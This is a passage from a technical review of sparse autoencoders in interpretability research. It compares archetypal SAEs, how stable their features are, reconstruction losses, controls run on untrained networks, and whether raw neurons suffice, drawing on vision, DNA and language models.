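Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, found the same instability in vision encoders and proposed a remedy. An ordinary SAE can point its features anywhere. An archetypal SAE builds them out of real activations:

1. Sort the training activations into 32,000 clusters and take the average of each cluster. These averages are the rows of a matrix *C*.
2. Make each feature direction a weighted average of those rows, with weights that are never negative and add up to one.
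3. In the relaxed version, add a small correction Λ of limited length, so that the dictionary is

$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

Training adjusts the weights *W* and the correction, while *C* stays fixed.

Fel and colleagues measure stability by pairing the features of two dictionaries one to one so that their average cosine similarity is as high as possible, then reporting that average. The table shows results for DINOv2, a widely used vision encoder. Semi-NMF and convex NMF are versions of non-negative matrix factorisation, and the last column comes from a separate test described below.

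| Method | Explained variance | Stability | Accuracy on collages |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 89.5% | 0.54 | 81.4% |
| SAE with L1 penalty | 83.9% | 0.71 | 80.5% |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.93 | 83.0% |
| Convex NMF | 55.5% | 0.93 | 76.5% |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 89.3% | 0.93 | 94.5% |

Fel and colleagues interpret a stability of about 0.5 to mean that half of the concepts reappear when the seed changes and half are new. The average alone doesn't show this, since the three directions in the plane also score 0.5 although none of them reappears. Paulo and Belrose's results make the interpretation more plausible, because most features in their SAEs had either a close match or a poor one.

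The archetypal SAE keeps nearly all of the TopK SAE's explained variance and is as stable as the older methods. But some of this stability may be built into the method. In the published code, the weights *W* start as an identity matrix, so each feature begins as one of the cluster averages. Runs that share the same clusters therefore start from the same dictionary, even with different seeds. The features in an archetypal dictionary are also more alike, which makes it easier to find a close match for each one in another run.

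The collage test is better evidence for the method because the correct answers are known. Fel and colleagues made pictures that each contain four objects, such as different gems, and checked whether any single feature could be used to detect a given object. The archetypal SAE was right about 94% of the time. The TopK SAE scored 81%, hardly better than principal component analysis at 80%. With 9 to 20 possible objects, always answering "absent" would be right 56% to 80% of the time, so the TopK SAE and principal component analysis had learned little that was useful for this task. However, the test gave each dictionary exactly as many features as there were objects, and SAEs normally have far more features than that.

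This agrees with the gene expression results, where older linear methods matched SAEs in Schuster's simulation and, on one measure, in AIDO.Cell. Whether an SAE improves on simpler decompositions seems to depend on scale and the type of SAE more than the popularity of SAEs suggests.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The usual scores understate how much an SAE's reconstruction loses. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024), a series of forum comments, estimates that replacing a language model's activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction typically reduces the model's performance to that of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Gao and colleagues had measured a similar loss in GPT-4.

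The share of loss recovered can make an SAE's reconstruction look better than it is, partly because the baseline is a model with a layer's activations set to zero. Suppose a model's prediction loss is 3.0, and zeroing the layer raises it to 10. If the SAE's reconstruction gives 3.3, it has "recovered" 96% of the loss. But losses fall so slowly as models grow that going from 3.3 back to 3.0 could take an enormous amount of training. Explaining a whole network with SAEs also requires inserting them at many layers, where the errors can add up.

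These figures are from 2024, and no equivalent scale exists for pictures or DNA. The effect is more directly visible in image generators. A reconstruction that explained 74% of the variance in SDXL Turbo's composition block still visibly changed the picture, and Mansi and colleagues' melting clock was distorted before they edited anything.

Olson and colleagues trained two simple classifiers on photographs, one using a vision encoder's original output and the other using the SAE's features. With DINOv2 as the encoder, the SAE-based classifier was slightly more accurate on ordinary photographs (83.8% versus 83.2%) but less accurate on paintings, cartoons and other artistic versions of the same objects (66.3% versus 75.2%). The SAE was also trained on photographs, so it may have had no features for what identifies an object in a drawing.

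On unfamiliar pictures, the SAE features did better than the original output in only 5 of 12 comparisons across three encoders and four image sets, although Olson and colleagues describe the features as better. With the ResNet encoder, the features did worse on all four sets. The information an SAE discards therefore depends on the input, which a single figure for explained variance does not show.

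### Features from untrained networks

Even an untrained network passes on enough information about its input for an SAE to find features that look interpretable.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether stability would expose such features by training SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automatically written labels could still score well, but the share of features that returned from run to run fell sharply, while the trained GPT-2 kept a large stable set. Retraining with another seed can therefore expose a problem that labelling misses. This might not work for archetypal SAEs, which tie their features to clusters of activations and so could be stable on a random network too.

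The direct control for DNA models is to repeat the analysis on an untrained copy, as *Decode-gLM* did. This control is less necessary for image generators, because an untrained generator doesn't make pictures. A feature that puts tiger stripes on a pirate must therefore act on something the network has learned.

Olson and colleagues ran a related control on DINOv2. They looked for features that were active on all the kinds of object in some natural group, such as whales or woodwind instruments, and on nothing else. They found 479 among the SAE features and 6 among the same number of random directions. None of the encoder's original coordinates qualified, but there were only an eighth as many, and coordinates are probably too rarely near zero to be active on only a small group. This is good evidence that SAE features capture more structure than random directions do. All three sets came from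 the trained encoder, so the test doesn't show what an untrained encoder would give.

### Whether the neurons are enough

If neurons are as easy to understand as Cammarata argued in October 2026, there is less reason to train an SAE. His figure that about 90% of neurons have one main role comes from a language model, but his essay also covers image classifiers. He retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original model's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99% to 100% in the retrained version. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one role and how much weight weak activations get.

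The following month, Shone and Dunlap studied only language models in their work for Anthropic. One neuron in Llama 3.1 is active both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but it has the same effect in both cases, making the model more likely to write "John".

Language models may also need only a small share of their neurons at a time. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92% of the activations in one group of neurons, the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. inneratom-ai replied that this left out a set of neurons that is always in use. With those included, the same rule keeps about 18% of the model's active neurons, though ranking them all together would require keeping only 12% for the same rise in loss. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits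 Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features.

In DNA models and image generators, SAE features have so far looked better than the alternatives, though often only slightly. They beat Evo 2's raw activations in most evaluations, and in RIEBench they matched SDXL Turbo's neurons while using far fewer units. Neither result answers Cammarata's argument. The Evo 2 comparison used a layer's outputs rather than its neurons. For SDXL Turbo, the researchers judged a neuron's consistency by the pictures where it was most active, which would have missed the single effect of the "John" neuron. A fairer test would measure what these models' neurons contribute to a picture or to a predicted base.

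### Finding things nobody has labelled

A supervised probe removed the melting clock more cleanly than an SAE did, but only because Mansi and colleagues already knew they wanted to remove clocks. With an SAE, *Decode-gLM* found a viral enhancer in a model that was supposed to have had no viruses in its training data. Nobody would have trained a probe to look for one there. This is the strongest reason to use an SAE on a DNA model, because biologists don't know everything such a model has learned.

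Not needing labels is a weaker argument for SAEs over neurons, which don't need labels either. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons steer language models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. SAEs have a clearer advantage where there are no neurons to read, such as at the output of a text encoder.

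Some disappointing edits may also come from choosing the wrong features. Researchers usually pick a feature because it is active on the right inputs, but it may not have the right effect. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) instead used the model's weights to predict which words each feature would promote, and selected features whose words belonged together. Removing one of these features changed the score of its top word by a median of 0.8 to 7.1 units, depending on the layer and model. Removing other features of the same size that were active at the same place changed it by 0.02 to 0.13.

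About a quarter of the features in the Gemma 2 models passed the researchers' selection, but that share depends mostly on where they set the cut-offs. They tested removing features, not steering with them, but the same reasoning applies to adding a feature because the model responds to the direction the feature writes, not to the inputs that activate it. In an image generator, a researcher can make this kind of selection by adding each candidate to a few pictures and keeping the ones that work. In a DNA model, the equivalent would be to select features by how they change the predicted bases, but that would not show what the new sequence would do in a cell.
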